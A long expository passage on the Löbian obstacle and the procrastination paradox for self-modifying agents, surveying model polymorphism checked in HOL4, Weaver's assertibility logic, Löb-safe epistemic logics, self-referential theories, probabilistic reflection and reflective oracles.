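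The number t serves the same purpose as κ did before. To wait, an agent with the button goal would need a proof that holds even for t = 0, when no inaccessible cardinal is available to justify trust in its successor. As with κ, a proof about an event t updates ahead can use t cardinals, so this version also loses strength as an event approaches. But even at t = 0 the agent has the full strength of HOL.

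### What HOL4 checked

Fallenstein and Kumar had to keep two copies of the logic apart: the "outer" HOL in which they worked, and an "inner" HOL that they described within it as a mathematical object. For any given statement φ, their software proves the reflection principle in three stages:

1. It translates φ into a formula of inner HOL and builds a model of inner HOL that includes all the definitions φ uses.
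2. It proves in HOL4 a "certificate theorem", which states that the formula is true in the model exactly if φ is true outside it. The software starts with the smallest parts of φ and works its way up to the whole.
3. It combines this certificate with a soundness theorem, which Kumar and colleagues had already proved in HOL4. This theorem states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model.

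The result is a theorem that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds. The theorem assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's basic infinite set. Fallenstein and Kumar also proved in HOL4 that such a cardinal provides the universe of sets that the model requires. They then extended the software to produce the version with LCA(t).

The software consists of about 1,800 lines of program code and about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. HOL4 checks each step before accepting a theorem, so an error in the program could stop it from producing a theorem but could not make HOL4 accept a false one. The software can produce a reflection principle even for a false statement. In that case, the principle shows that inner HOL does not prove the statement, assuming the large cardinal exists.

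Users still have to list the definitions their statement relies on, although Fallenstein and Kumar supply tools for this. The software does not accept definitions that come with new axioms, because the axioms could be false. The assumption LCA(t + 1) for every t also remains unproved in HOL4. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal is enough to construct a model in which it holds. A Mahlo cardinal is an inaccessible cardinal whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often study the assumption that one exists, but it is much stronger than the consistency of ZFC, which the consistency chain relies on.

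The operating system was only an illustration. "Safe" is a placeholder for any property of two numbers, and the paper's concrete example is "v is not equal to t + 1". HOL4 therefore checked the step that lets an agent rely on its successor's proofs, but not any agent that uses this step. Fallenstein and Kumar left building a self-modifying system to future work.

Kumar then led that project, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Soares (2016) reported in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that it was "slow going" because HOL needed further development. An intern at MIRI was working on something similar in another kind of logic. Kumar later joined DeepMind. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) is an interview about the same problem.

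*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system that changes itself only on the basis of checked proofs, though it does not use model polymorphism. The system is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), in which each level runs the one below it. A program can propose changes to the level that runs it. A "gate" accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that the change extends the old behaviour without altering it. For example, the gate accepts a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

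Programs can also change a gate's rules, but only through the gate one level up. The requirement that changes preserve the old behaviour is stricter than Fallenstein and Kumar intended, since they hoped to let a system adopt a new proof checker that accepts more proofs than the old one, as long as everything it accepts is true. Amin lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions.

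### The 2016 reviews

The Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of MIRI's recent papers. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes one review of the HOL paper by an outside expert and two by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

The outside expert called the result an important milestone and knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could support such reasoning to any depth. Logicians already knew that a system needs layers of some kind to check its own proofs safely, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this purpose in the proof assistant Coq. The working implementation and the connection to software that updates itself were new. The expert estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project right away.

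But the expert also noted that nobody had tried the method on a real self-updating program, where it might fail in ways that are hard to predict. Fallenstein and Kumar had described HOL's proofs inside HOL, but they did not seem to have written a proof checker there that could run, which is a basic component of a system that receives proofs along with its updates. Soares, who replied for MIRI, agreed with this assessment.

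The funder's advisers mainly doubted that the problem matters for AI. The first thought the paper was a meaningful step forward and about as promising as other research on AI safety. But this adviser expected that a system would not meet the obstacle at all if it reasoned with probabilities and judged its own reliability by the kinds of evidence that people use. The second adviser thought it was the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected future agents to rely mostly on heuristics and use logic only where it is useful.

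Soares agreed with much of this and wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". One aim was to encourage developers of verification tools to support self-modifying systems. Another was to understand reasoning about oneself in the setting where mathematics has the best tools. Soares also agreed that sound probabilistic methods would probably avoid the problem, since people manage to trust themselves most of the time. Soares still disagreed about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

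Soares replied to the point about heuristics that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method will probably not work well either. That is a reason to study the ideal case, but it does not show that a heuristic agent would put off a task forever. People are imperfect reasoners, yet they can trust their later selves and still get things done. Whether the paradox can arise without proofs depends on the method that replaces them.

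The second adviser also suggested two simpler solutions. The first was to add trust axioms repeatedly, up to any finite depth. Soares replied that a big enough number would treat the symptom, whereas MIRI wanted to learn why current models of reasoning cannot handle self-reference. The suggestion seems adequate for engineering, because a system that allows a billion rewrites will rarely need more. Model polymorphism is similar in that it also relies on a finite number of layers in each case, but the proof does not have to fix the number in advance. The second suggestion was to let the agent improve separate parts of itself, as long as each part keeps some fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried this and it had not helped.

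Soares also disputed the first adviser's statement that polymorphism had not yet appeared in peer-reviewed work, citing the 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Soares. That paper presents the finite ladder and the chain that trusts Π1 statements, but it does not discuss polymorphism.

### What Demski still finds missing

Demski writes in *Vingean Reflection* that model polymorphism passes both halves of the double test, as the consistency chain does. To work out what was still missing, participants in a MIRI workshop discussed three more tests of whether an agent can trust itself.

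The first is the "AI suicide problem", in which an agent with a strict safety goal may prefer to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it keeps running. The consistency chain lets the agent create a slightly different successor instead, but then the agent prefers to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. An agent that uses model polymorphism can leave its code alone, so it passes the test. Yudkowsky objected that it passes only on a technicality, because it trusts its future self only because that self is in the future. The schema takes one away from κ, and the passing of a time step makes up for it.

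When no time passes, nothing makes up for the lost step. In the "imitation problem", an agent faces a long calculation and sees that an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, has already done it and chosen an action. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, so it should be able to skip the calculation and take the same action. But the copy has proved in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps, and the agent can infer from this only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, while its own rule requires κ.

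One reader replied that an agent should not pass this test. If it trusted such evidence, someone could get it to take any action by telling it that it was about to do so, because it would conclude that the action must be safe. The reader argued that some version of the agent must have done the checking. Demski then changed the problem so that the agent knows its copy decided without imitating anyone. Copying the decision then seems reasonable, and the agent's inability to do so is a real limitation. The reader's objection also describes the procrastination paradox well, since every agent in the paradox relies on a check that no agent carries out.

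The "notebook problem" concerns trust in one's past self. An agent proves a difficult theorem and, because it is out of memory, writes only the result in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it once had a proof. Most of the agents considered so far cannot conclude from this that the theorem is true, so they have to prove it again. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should act on "φ is provable" as if it were φ. Demski thought that this solves the notebook problem in a sense, but not the imitation problem or the original Löbian obstacle.

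Two other gaps on Demski's list have less to do with self-trust. Nobody had combined model polymorphism or the consistency chain with reasoning about probabilities, although some participants were trying to at the end of the workshop. The methods also still had to be connected to decision theory before they could handle choices more complicated than whether an action is provably safe. Demski and colleagues have since turned to agents that maximise expected utility, and they sketch conditions under which such an agent would keep its own way of making decisions.

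## Other notions of trust: warrant and weaker logics

In both the consistency chain and Tκ, trust is a step from "there is a proof of φ" to φ, but the two differ in when the step is allowed. In Weaver's (2013) *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the agent concludes from "there is a proof of φ" only that φ is assertible, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification, or warrant, for asserting it. The agent then acts on the warrant.

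A change like this may avoid Löb's theorem and still leave the button unpressed. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant said that the known systems that press the button lack the desired trust in successors, and that two candidates for tiling fail to press it.

### Four things a proof-bound agent cannot do

Weaver describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, an agent M may act once it has proved a statement A in a theory S.

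- M builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M still has to check that proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out.
- M has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but A's own proof would be astronomically long.
- A has the form "for every n, P(n)". M has shown that S proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, but cannot prove A itself.
- M has proved "either A is true or S proves A", without knowing which.

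Letting M act on "S proves A" as if it were A handles the assistant and the very long proof, but not the other two cases. Deleting every mention of provability would turn some true statements into false ones. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which would become "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### The axioms for "assertible"

Write Wφ for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms are:

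1. W(A or B) if and only if WA or WB.
2. W(A and B) if and only if WA and WB.
3. If WA(n) for some n, then W(for some n, A(n)).
4. W(for every n, A(n)) if and only if WA(n) for every n.
5. If W(A → B) and WA, then WB.
6. A → WA. Weaver calls this "capture".

The logic deliberately omits the reverse of capture, WA → A, because accepting it would mean accepting that all justifications are sound, including those that use WA → A itself. The logic is also intuitionistic, so it does not assume "A or not A" for statements that mention W.

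A version of the liar paradox shows why the reverse of capture must be dropped. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, then by capture it would be assertible, but it would also not be assertible, so L is false. With the axiom WL → L, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, a contradiction. Without that axiom, the reasoning stops at "L is false".

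Let S be a theory of arithmetic that includes PA, and let S⁺ be S with these axioms and one more, which states that all the others are assertible. S⁺ then proves this single sentence about itself:

for every φ, if S⁺ proves φ, then Wφ.

The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The other axioms are assertible by the extra axiom, which is itself assertible by capture. Axioms 4 and 5 then show that each further line is assertible if the earlier ones are. In this sense S⁺ verifies its own soundness. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but this does not contradict Gödel's theorem because S⁺ does not prove that it is consistent.

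A warrant would be of little use if false statements could have one. Weaver proves that if S is sound and φ is a false statement of arithmetic, S⁺ proves none of φ, Wφ, WWφ and so on. This can fail if S is unsound. For example, if S is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", S⁺ is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver then adds a "box rule" for agents, under which WA permits whatever A permits. With this rule, all four situations have the intended result. From "every P(n) has a proof", for example, S⁺ infers that every P(n) is assertible and, by axiom 4, that "for every n, P(n)" is assertible.

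### The thesis advisor's theorem

Weaver presented these ideas in a tutorial on the first day of the December 2013 workshop, and Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) responded the same day. The reply deals with the simplest version, in which an agent acts on a PA-proof of A, a PA-proof that PA proves A, a PA-proof that PA proves that PA proves A, and so on.

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt about it. If the assistant also follows this relaxed standard, it displays A when it has found any item on the list. The agent then knows that A is provable at some level n, but it needs to know n to use A. If the display shows only A, the agent cannot rely on an assistant that reasons exactly as it does.

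Fallenstein thought this refusal might be right and explained why with a parable. A young mathematician accepts a surprising theorem from her thesis advisor after checking that the advisor reasons impeccably. The advisor accepted it from her own advisor in the same way, and so on through an infinite past. Each mathematician's proof relies on her advisor having a proof, and nobody ever proved the theorem itself. The button argument has the same structure, except that the chain runs into the future.

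Fallenstein concluded that something has to decrease along the chain and reach zero at the person who did the work. In the sequence from T7 down to ZFC, the strength of the theory decreases. In Weaver's scheme, the displayed number can decrease instead. An assistant that learned A from a display showing 1584 has to show at least 1585, so the original proof is at most 1585 links away, and everyone in the chain can use PA.

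A commenter replied that only the first advisor needs to actually prove things, if each later one trusts its predecessor by axiom. This works for trust in one's ancestors, as the commenter acknowledged, but an agent that approves successors without limit has no last successor to do the proving.

### Weaver's agents and the button

Weaver does not discuss the button goal, and there seems to be no published analysis of how these agents would handle it, but the axioms determine most of the answer.

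Let P be the statement "some agent presses the button", and write WᵏP for P with k W's in front. Each agent presses by default and waits only if, for some definite k, it has an S⁺-proof of WᵏP. The base theory S is sound. The argument for waiting now goes like this:

1. The successor either presses or has an S⁺-proof of WᵏP for some k.
2. If it presses, P is true.
3. If it has the proof, then WᵏP is assertible, which gives one more W in front of P.
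4. So in either case, there is some number of W's with which P holds.

The box rule requires a particular number, and line 4 does not supply one. Fallenstein found this gap in the case of the assistant. The agent therefore has no general argument for waiting. A clever suggester cannot make the agents wait forever either, because P would then be false and S⁺ would have proved WᵏP for an ordinary number k, which Weaver's theorem rules out. The agents do press the button, but an agent also has no general argument for approving an exact copy of itself.

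Giving the agents a countdown helps a little. An agent that accepts up to seven W's can approve a successor that accepts up to six, and so on down to an agent that needs a plain proof of P. All these agents use S⁺, so none loses mathematical strength, but the countdown again limits the number of rewrites in advance.

### Delegation without end

Weaver wanted to remove the limit. The proposal introduces an endless supply of new constants κ1, κ2, κ3, ..., with an axiom κ1 = κ2 + 1, an axiom κ2 = κ3 + 1, and so on. Agent M1 takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to the goal G with κ1 W's in front. Its successor M2 needs κ2 W's, which is one fewer. M1 approves M2 as follows:

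1. M2 will take some action b, and it does so only with a proof of "if M2 takes b, then G with κ2 W's".
2. By self-verification, the statement it has proved is assertible.
3. M2 takes b, and by capture this is assertible too. So "G with κ2 W's" is assertible.
4. That is G with κ2 + 1 W's, or κ1 W's, as M1's rule requires.

M2 approves M3 in the same way, and so on forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number and admits that the construction is nonstandard.

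If G is "some agent presses the button", these four lines already justify waiting. Handing over control counts as an action, so each agent may hand over to the next, and no agent ever presses the button. The proposal avoids the Löbian obstacle but falls into the procrastination paradox.

There is a further difficulty. Weaver assumes that the enlarged system still verifies its own soundness and still gives no warrant to false statements of arithmetic. It cannot do both:

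1. The first m axioms for the constants prove that κ1 ≥ m. The system can verify this, so it proves "for every m, there is a proof that κ1 ≥ m".
2. By self-verification, "κ1 ≥ m" is assertible for every m.
3. By axiom 4, "κ1 is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
4. The system refutes that statement, since κ1 + 1 is larger than κ1. By capture, the refutation is assertible as well, and so is 0 = 1.

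Once 0 = 1 is assertible, every statement is, and M1's rule permits any action for the sake of any goal, including destroying the button. The system can still be consistent, as it was when S contained the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". In both cases the cause is an unsound base theory. Here, no ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms for the constants.

Leaving those axioms out of the self-verification would block line 2. But M2 needs them to approve M3, so M1 could no longer verify M2's reasoning.

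### Logics without positive introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists describe reasoners with logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's proof works for these operators too, if the logic can express self-referring sentences and contains counterparts of the three facts about provability. The two that matter here are necessitation (whatever the logic proves, the agent knows) and positive introspection (if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ).

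The standard logics also contain the truth axiom Kφ → φ for knowledge, or an axiom that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach says that a logic "crashes" when either axiom is combined with Löb's theorem. With the truth axiom, for example, the agent knows every statement. Ahrenbach shows that such crashes occur in the most widely used logics, including the one that Jaakko Hintikka proposed in the 1960s.

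Ahrenbach avoids the problem by dropping positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. Giving up the truth axiom would also work, but Ahrenbach rejects this because an agent could then know something false. In the new logics, an agent can know φ without being able to infer that it knows φ. It can infer only the much weaker claim that it does not know that it doesn't know φ. For belief, Ahrenbach adds the axiom that an agent who believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. A stronger axiom, that the agent believes all its beliefs are knowledge, would restore positive introspection for belief.

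The derivation of Löb's theorem now fails, which is what Ahrenbach means by "Löb-safe". But for knowledge, the truth axiom and necessitation cause the same trouble without any introspection. Take a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if I know ψ, then φ", where φ can be anything at all:

1. If I know ψ, then ψ is true, by the truth axiom.
2. So if I know ψ, then "if I know ψ, then φ" is true, and therefore φ is true.
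3. Line 2 is just ψ, so the logic has proved ψ.
4. By necessitation, I know ψ. By line 2, φ is true.

This is Curry's paradox with "known" in place of "true". David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a closely related paradox, the paradox of the knower, in 1960. Ahrenbach's logics are consistent as long as no such ψ is provably equivalent to the statement about itself. But Ahrenbach reasonably insists that an agent of human ability can reason about sentences like ψ. An agent that can do arithmetic can prove the equivalence by the diagonal lemma if K applies to coded sentences.

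The paper does not discuss the button, and its agents do not act. But suppose an agent and its identical successors wait only if they know that waiting is as good as pressing. Line 4 of the six-line proof is then an instance of the truth axiom. None of the other lines uses introspection, the step that Ahrenbach removed from Löb's proof, so the argument for waiting still holds, and the agent knows its conclusion by necessitation. The agent therefore waits, and so do all its successors.

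If the agents act on belief instead, no axiom lets an agent infer "waiting is fine" from "my successor believes that waiting is fine", so it cannot derive line 4. It then has no general argument for waiting and presses the button by default. For the same reason, it cannot approve a successor that acts on its own beliefs.

### Knowing that one is right, or knowing which program one is

*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) makes the trade-off exact for theories that can refer to their own theorems and to each other's. Such a theory may contain its own truth, meaning the axiom "if I prove φ, then φ" for every φ. It may also contain its own code, meaning axioms stating that a particular program n lists its theorems. A theory that contains both, along with some basic arithmetic, is untrue.

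Let L be a sentence equivalent to "program n does not list L". The theory can prove that if n lists L, then the theory proves L, so L is true and n does not list L. It follows that n does not list L, which is equivalent to L, so the theory has proved L. If n lists the theory's theorems, then n lists L, and L is false. So either L or the statement about the code is false.

A truthful machine can safely have half of this knowledge. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, that it can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which one. Alexander showed in 2014 that it can know exactly which program it is if it doesn't have to know that it is truthful.

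The 2020 paper extends both results to infinite families of theories, arranged in an order that a program can list and that has no infinite descending sequence. In one kind of family, each theory proves the exact code of every theory, including itself, and the truth of those below it. In the other kind, each theory proves its own truth and the truth and exact code of those below it. It proves only that each of the rest has some code. Alexander proves that for every such order there are families of both kinds whose theories are all true.

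Alexander writes about theories rather than agents and does not discuss the button. If an agent's theory includes all the codes, the outcome is the same as with a finite ladder. The agent can approve any successor whose theory is lower in the order, and some agent eventually presses the button.

An agent whose theory knows its own truth seems to have line 4 of the waiting argument, but it cannot use the argument to justify waiting. Line 2 comes from reading the successor's code and establishes that a certain program has accepted a proof, while the agent's trust covers only "what I prove". To connect the two, the agent would have to know that the program checks proofs in the agent's own theory, and a true theory that knows its own truth cannot contain that knowledge. Without it, the agent also cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

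Alexander shows that an order with an endless descent cannot do better if the theories also have a few basic axioms about ordinals that programs can describe. If one theory can prove what another's code is and that the other is true, it can collect all the ordinals that the other recognises and describe a larger one. Each theory further down the order therefore reaches a smaller ordinal than the one before, so the descent must end, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

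Without the axioms about ordinals, some orders with an endless descent do have families of true theories. Alexander proves this by contradiction, without constructing an example. If no such order existed, the property of having no endless descent would be definable from the truths of arithmetic, but logicians know that it is too complex for that.

These families do not conflict with the button argument, which applies to chains that a program can list. The theories in such a chain prove a falsehood, whereas the theories in these families are all true, so no program can list an endless descending chain in one of these orders. An agent at the top could approve any successor lower down, but no program could keep choosing lower successors forever.

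## Replacing proof with probability

The agents described so far need a proof before they take any action other than their fallback. People rarely have proofs about their own future behavior, so they act on confidence instead. An agent could also act on confidence if it gave every statement a probability, including statements about its own probabilities. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that such a system can describe its own beliefs almost exactly without contradiction. A year later, Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox also arises in this system.

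### A language with its own probabilities

A language that contained its own truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out, could express the liar sentence "this sentence is not true". Such sentences can be treated as neither true nor false, but MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) points out that many ordinary statements then have no truth value either. The four researchers instead gave each sentence a probability, which preserves some information about sentences that are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

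Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop. According to Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent the week proving that one version after another would not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work.

Soares explains the construction in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*. Roughly speaking, it gives each model of a base theory, such as ZFC, a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and defines P(φ) as the total weight of the models in which φ holds. Theorems of the base theory then have probability 1, and contradictions have probability 0.

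Next, add a symbol Pr to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities. P(φ) is the probability that the system actually gives φ, and Pr(φ) is the system's own term for that number. Nothing yet connects the two. The system could give φ probability 1 and also be certain that Pr(φ) is not 1, where "certain" means that it gives a sentence probability 1. The reflection principle supplies the connection. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

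if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

For example, a system that gives rain a probability of 0.65 is certain that it gives rain a probability between 0.64 and 0.66.

### Why a small margin defuses the liar

No system that satisfies this condition can also satisfy its converse, which says that whenever the system is certain of such a range, the range is correct. This is because the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1".

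1. Suppose P(G) < 1. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr(G) < 1, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, a contradiction.
2. Therefore P(G) = 1, and the system is certain that Pr(G) < 1. By the converse, P(G) < 1, which is a contradiction again.

Without the converse, line 2 ends at its first sentence and there is no contradiction. The system is certain of G, although G is false. It is also certain that Pr(G) is above every fraction below 1, such as 0.999. It is wrong only about whether Pr(G) is exactly 1 or is below 1 by less than any positive fraction.

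Yudkowsky gives a milder example, the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the system gave it a probability above 0.3, it would be certain that it had done so and would have to give the sentence probability 0. If the system gave it a probability below 0.3, it would have to give it probability 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.3. The system is certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is not.

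In the discussion of the announcement, a coauthor of the paper called this a modest limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that little more precision is possible. Adding one axiom to a minimal theory of probability makes the theory inconsistent. The axiom is that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1, which is the counterpart of fact (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem. The inconsistency comes from a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

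1. The theory is certain that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false.
2. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, the theory is certain of that, and so by line 1 it is certain that λ is false. But λ and its negation cannot both have probability 1.
3. So λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ. The theory has now proved λ, and it gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. This contradicts the first half of the line.

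The reflection principle avoids this because it uses strict inequalities. If P(φ) = 1, the principle implies only that, for each fraction below 1, the system is certain that Pr(φ) is above it.

The proof that some P satisfies the principle starts with any candidate P and lists all the true statements of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b" about its values. Some coherent probability functions assign probability 1 to every statement on this list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one P assigns probability 1 to every statement on its own list. The proof does not show how to compute such a P.

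### What the system cannot believe about itself

The reflection principle is true of P, but Soares reports that a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement of that principle. More strongly, P must give probability 0 to the combined statement that Pr is coherent, gives probability 1 to every theorem of the base theory, and obeys the reflection principle.

Suppose instead that P(R) > 0, and let G be equivalent to "Pr(G and R) < Pr(R)".

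1. Assume that R and G are both true. Then some fraction lies strictly between Pr(G and R) and Pr(R). By R, the system is certain that the first number is below this fraction and the second above it, so it is certain of G. But then Pr(G and R) = Pr(R), which contradicts G. So if R is true, G is false.
2. The base theory can prove line 1, so P(G and R) = 0. This is less than P(R).
3. By the actual reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr(G and R) < Pr(R), which means it is certain of G. So P(G and R) = P(R), which is greater than 0 and contradicts line 2.

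An agent that uses P therefore has much the same difficulty as an agent that uses ZFC. An outside observer can see that the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are accurate, but the agent assigns this general claim probability zero. The agent still knows the probability it assigns to any single sentence to within an arbitrarily small margin.

It was unclear from the start whether that is enough for an agent to approve its successors. Yudkowsky cautioned in his announcement that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone had a computable version and had worked through a self-modifying agent that used it. *Vingean Reflection*, written after a later workshop, still lists as unknown whether Christiano's system gets past the obstacle.

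### The button argument with probabilities

In May 2014, MIRI released "Procrastination in probabilistic logic", a short technical report by Fallenstein. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it shows that Christiano's system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

The reflection principle leads to the paradox in a few lines. As before, let B(k) be the statement "some agent numbered k or higher presses the button". Pressing is worth 1 to agent m, and waiting is worth P(B(m+1)), the probability that a later agent will press. Suppose agent m presses if P(B(m+1)) < 1 and otherwise waits. The system includes this rule, written with the symbol Pr in place of P.

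Now suppose that P(B(n+1)) < 1 for some n.

1. If an agent from n+2 on presses, then so does an agent from n+1 on. So P(B(n+2)) is no greater than P(B(n+1)), and it is also below 1.
2. So the system is certain that Pr(B(n+2)) < 1. **This line uses the reflection principle.**
3. By the rule, agent n+1 presses if Pr(B(n+2)) < 1. So the system is certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. If agent n+1 presses, then B(n+1) is true. So P(B(n+1)) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

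P(B(n+1)) is therefore 1 for every n, so every agent waits. Nobody ever presses the button, even though the system assigns probability 1 to someone pressing it. Line 2 replaces the trust schema from the earlier versions. Each agent trusts its successor, which shares its beliefs, to press the button unless the successor is certain that pressing is unnecessary.

The same small margin that lets the liar sentence have a probability also allows this false certainty. For each agent with an ordinary number m, the system is certain that Pr(B(m+1)) is at least 0.999, at least 0.9999, and so on. But it can still believe that some later agent will be less than certain, by an amount smaller than any positive fraction, and will therefore press the button.

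Requiring less than certainty from the agents does not help. If they press only when the probability is below 0.99, then by the same four-line argument P(B(n+1)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and again nobody presses. If P(B(n+1)) is above 0.99 for every n, the system assigns probability 1 to each individual agent waiting, but also assigns probability above 0.99 to the false claim that some agent will press. This is the probabilistic counterpart of ω-inconsistency, and it again arises because the system gives weight to models in which an agent with a non-standard number presses.

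A wider margin of error would block line 2. If the system knew its own probabilities only to within 0.01, then P(B(n+2)) could be just below 1 without the system being certain of that. But every P that obeys the original principle also obeys this looser one, so the false belief would still be possible. The agents would also know less about how their successors decide.

A related theory of truth, based on Łukasiewicz logic, has a similar flaw. In this logic, sentences have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the liar can be exactly half true. In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, the philosopher Hartry Field considered the theory the most successful of the many he had examined up to that point, but he gave it up because Greg Restall had proved that it becomes ω-inconsistent when it includes the quantifiers "for every" and "for some". *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field gave it up too hastily.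 That may be so for a theory of truth, but this kind of false "for some" statement can mislead an agent with the button goal.

P can also lead an agent to a poor decision even without a delay, as a reader of Yudkowsky's announcement showed. Let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.1", so P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9. Option B pays 5. An agent that compares the payoffs it would expect if it took each option may still choose B. If it is certain it will choose B, then choosing A has probability 0 or close to it. The reflection principle hardly limits what the agent believes about such an unlikely case, so it may believe that G would probably be true if it chose A.

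### Reflective oracles

The system P contains more than an agent needs to predict other agents. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not work out itself. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an oracle that keeps the central idea of P but answers only questions about programs, which can themselves consult the oracle.

A question consists of a program M, which may toss coins, and a number p. If M always finishes, the rules are:

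- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

The oracle avoids the liar paradox because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1, then does the opposite. A definite yes or no would always be wrong. But suppose the query is whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and the oracle answers yes or no with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so a random answer is allowed. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once.

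An agent with such an oracle can reason about a successor with the same oracle without being stronger than that successor. This makes reflective oracles a candidate for tiling. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, used them to restate the button problem.

### The oracle version in full

For each number i, there is an agent i and a program B(i). Agent i wants itself or a later agent to press the button, and B(i) should output 1 if one of them does. Let a(i) be the probability that agent i presses the button, and b(i) the probability that B(i) outputs 1.

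Agent i asks the oracle whether B(i+1) outputs 1 with probability greater than 1. It presses if the answer is "no" and waits if it is "yes". Although no probability is greater than 1, the oracle is only required to answer "no" if b(i+1) is below 1. If b(i+1) is exactly 1, it may give either answer. So the agent must press if it is less than certain that a later agent will, and otherwise it may press or wait.

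Let Q(i) be the program that runs agent i and B(i+1) and outputs 1 if either of them does. B(i) uses the oracle to imitate Q(i) instead of running it, because running it would start B(i+1), which would start B(i+2), and so on without end. B(i) first queries the oracle on whether Q(i) outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". On tails, it repeats the query and coin toss, replacing 1/2 with 3/4 after a "yes" or 1/4 after a "no", and continues halving the range until a toss lands heads.

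This procedure finishes with probability 1 and has the same output probabilities as Q(i). For example, if Q(i) outputs 1 with probability 2/3, the answers alternate between "yes" and "no", starting with "yes". B(i) then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3.

B(i) outputs 0 only when both parts of Q(i) would, so the probabilities must satisfy two conditions for every i:

b(i) = 1 − (1 − a(i)) · (1 − b(i+1))

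if b(i+1) < 1, then a(i) = 1

Together, these conditions force every b(i) to be 1:

1. Suppose b(i) < 1 for some i.
2. By the equation, b(i+1) is no greater than b(i), so b(i+1) < 1.
3. Agent i must then press, so a(i) = 1.
4. By the equation, b(i) = 1, which contradicts line 1.

When every b(i) is 1, the conditions do not restrict a(i). The equation becomes 1 = 1 − (1 − a(i)) · 0, which holds for any a(i), and the rule about pressing no longer applies. The agents could all press, agent 5 could be the only one to press, or each could press with probability one half. They could also all wait, in which case every program B(i) would output 1 with certainty, as if someone were going to press, even though nobody does.

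This solution to the equations extends to a complete reflective oracle. *Reflective Oracles* proves that one can fix an oracle's answers to some questions and still find answers to all the others that obey the rules. Here, the fixed answers are the ones that make every agent wait. The button programs ask only about one another, so the other answers do not affect them.

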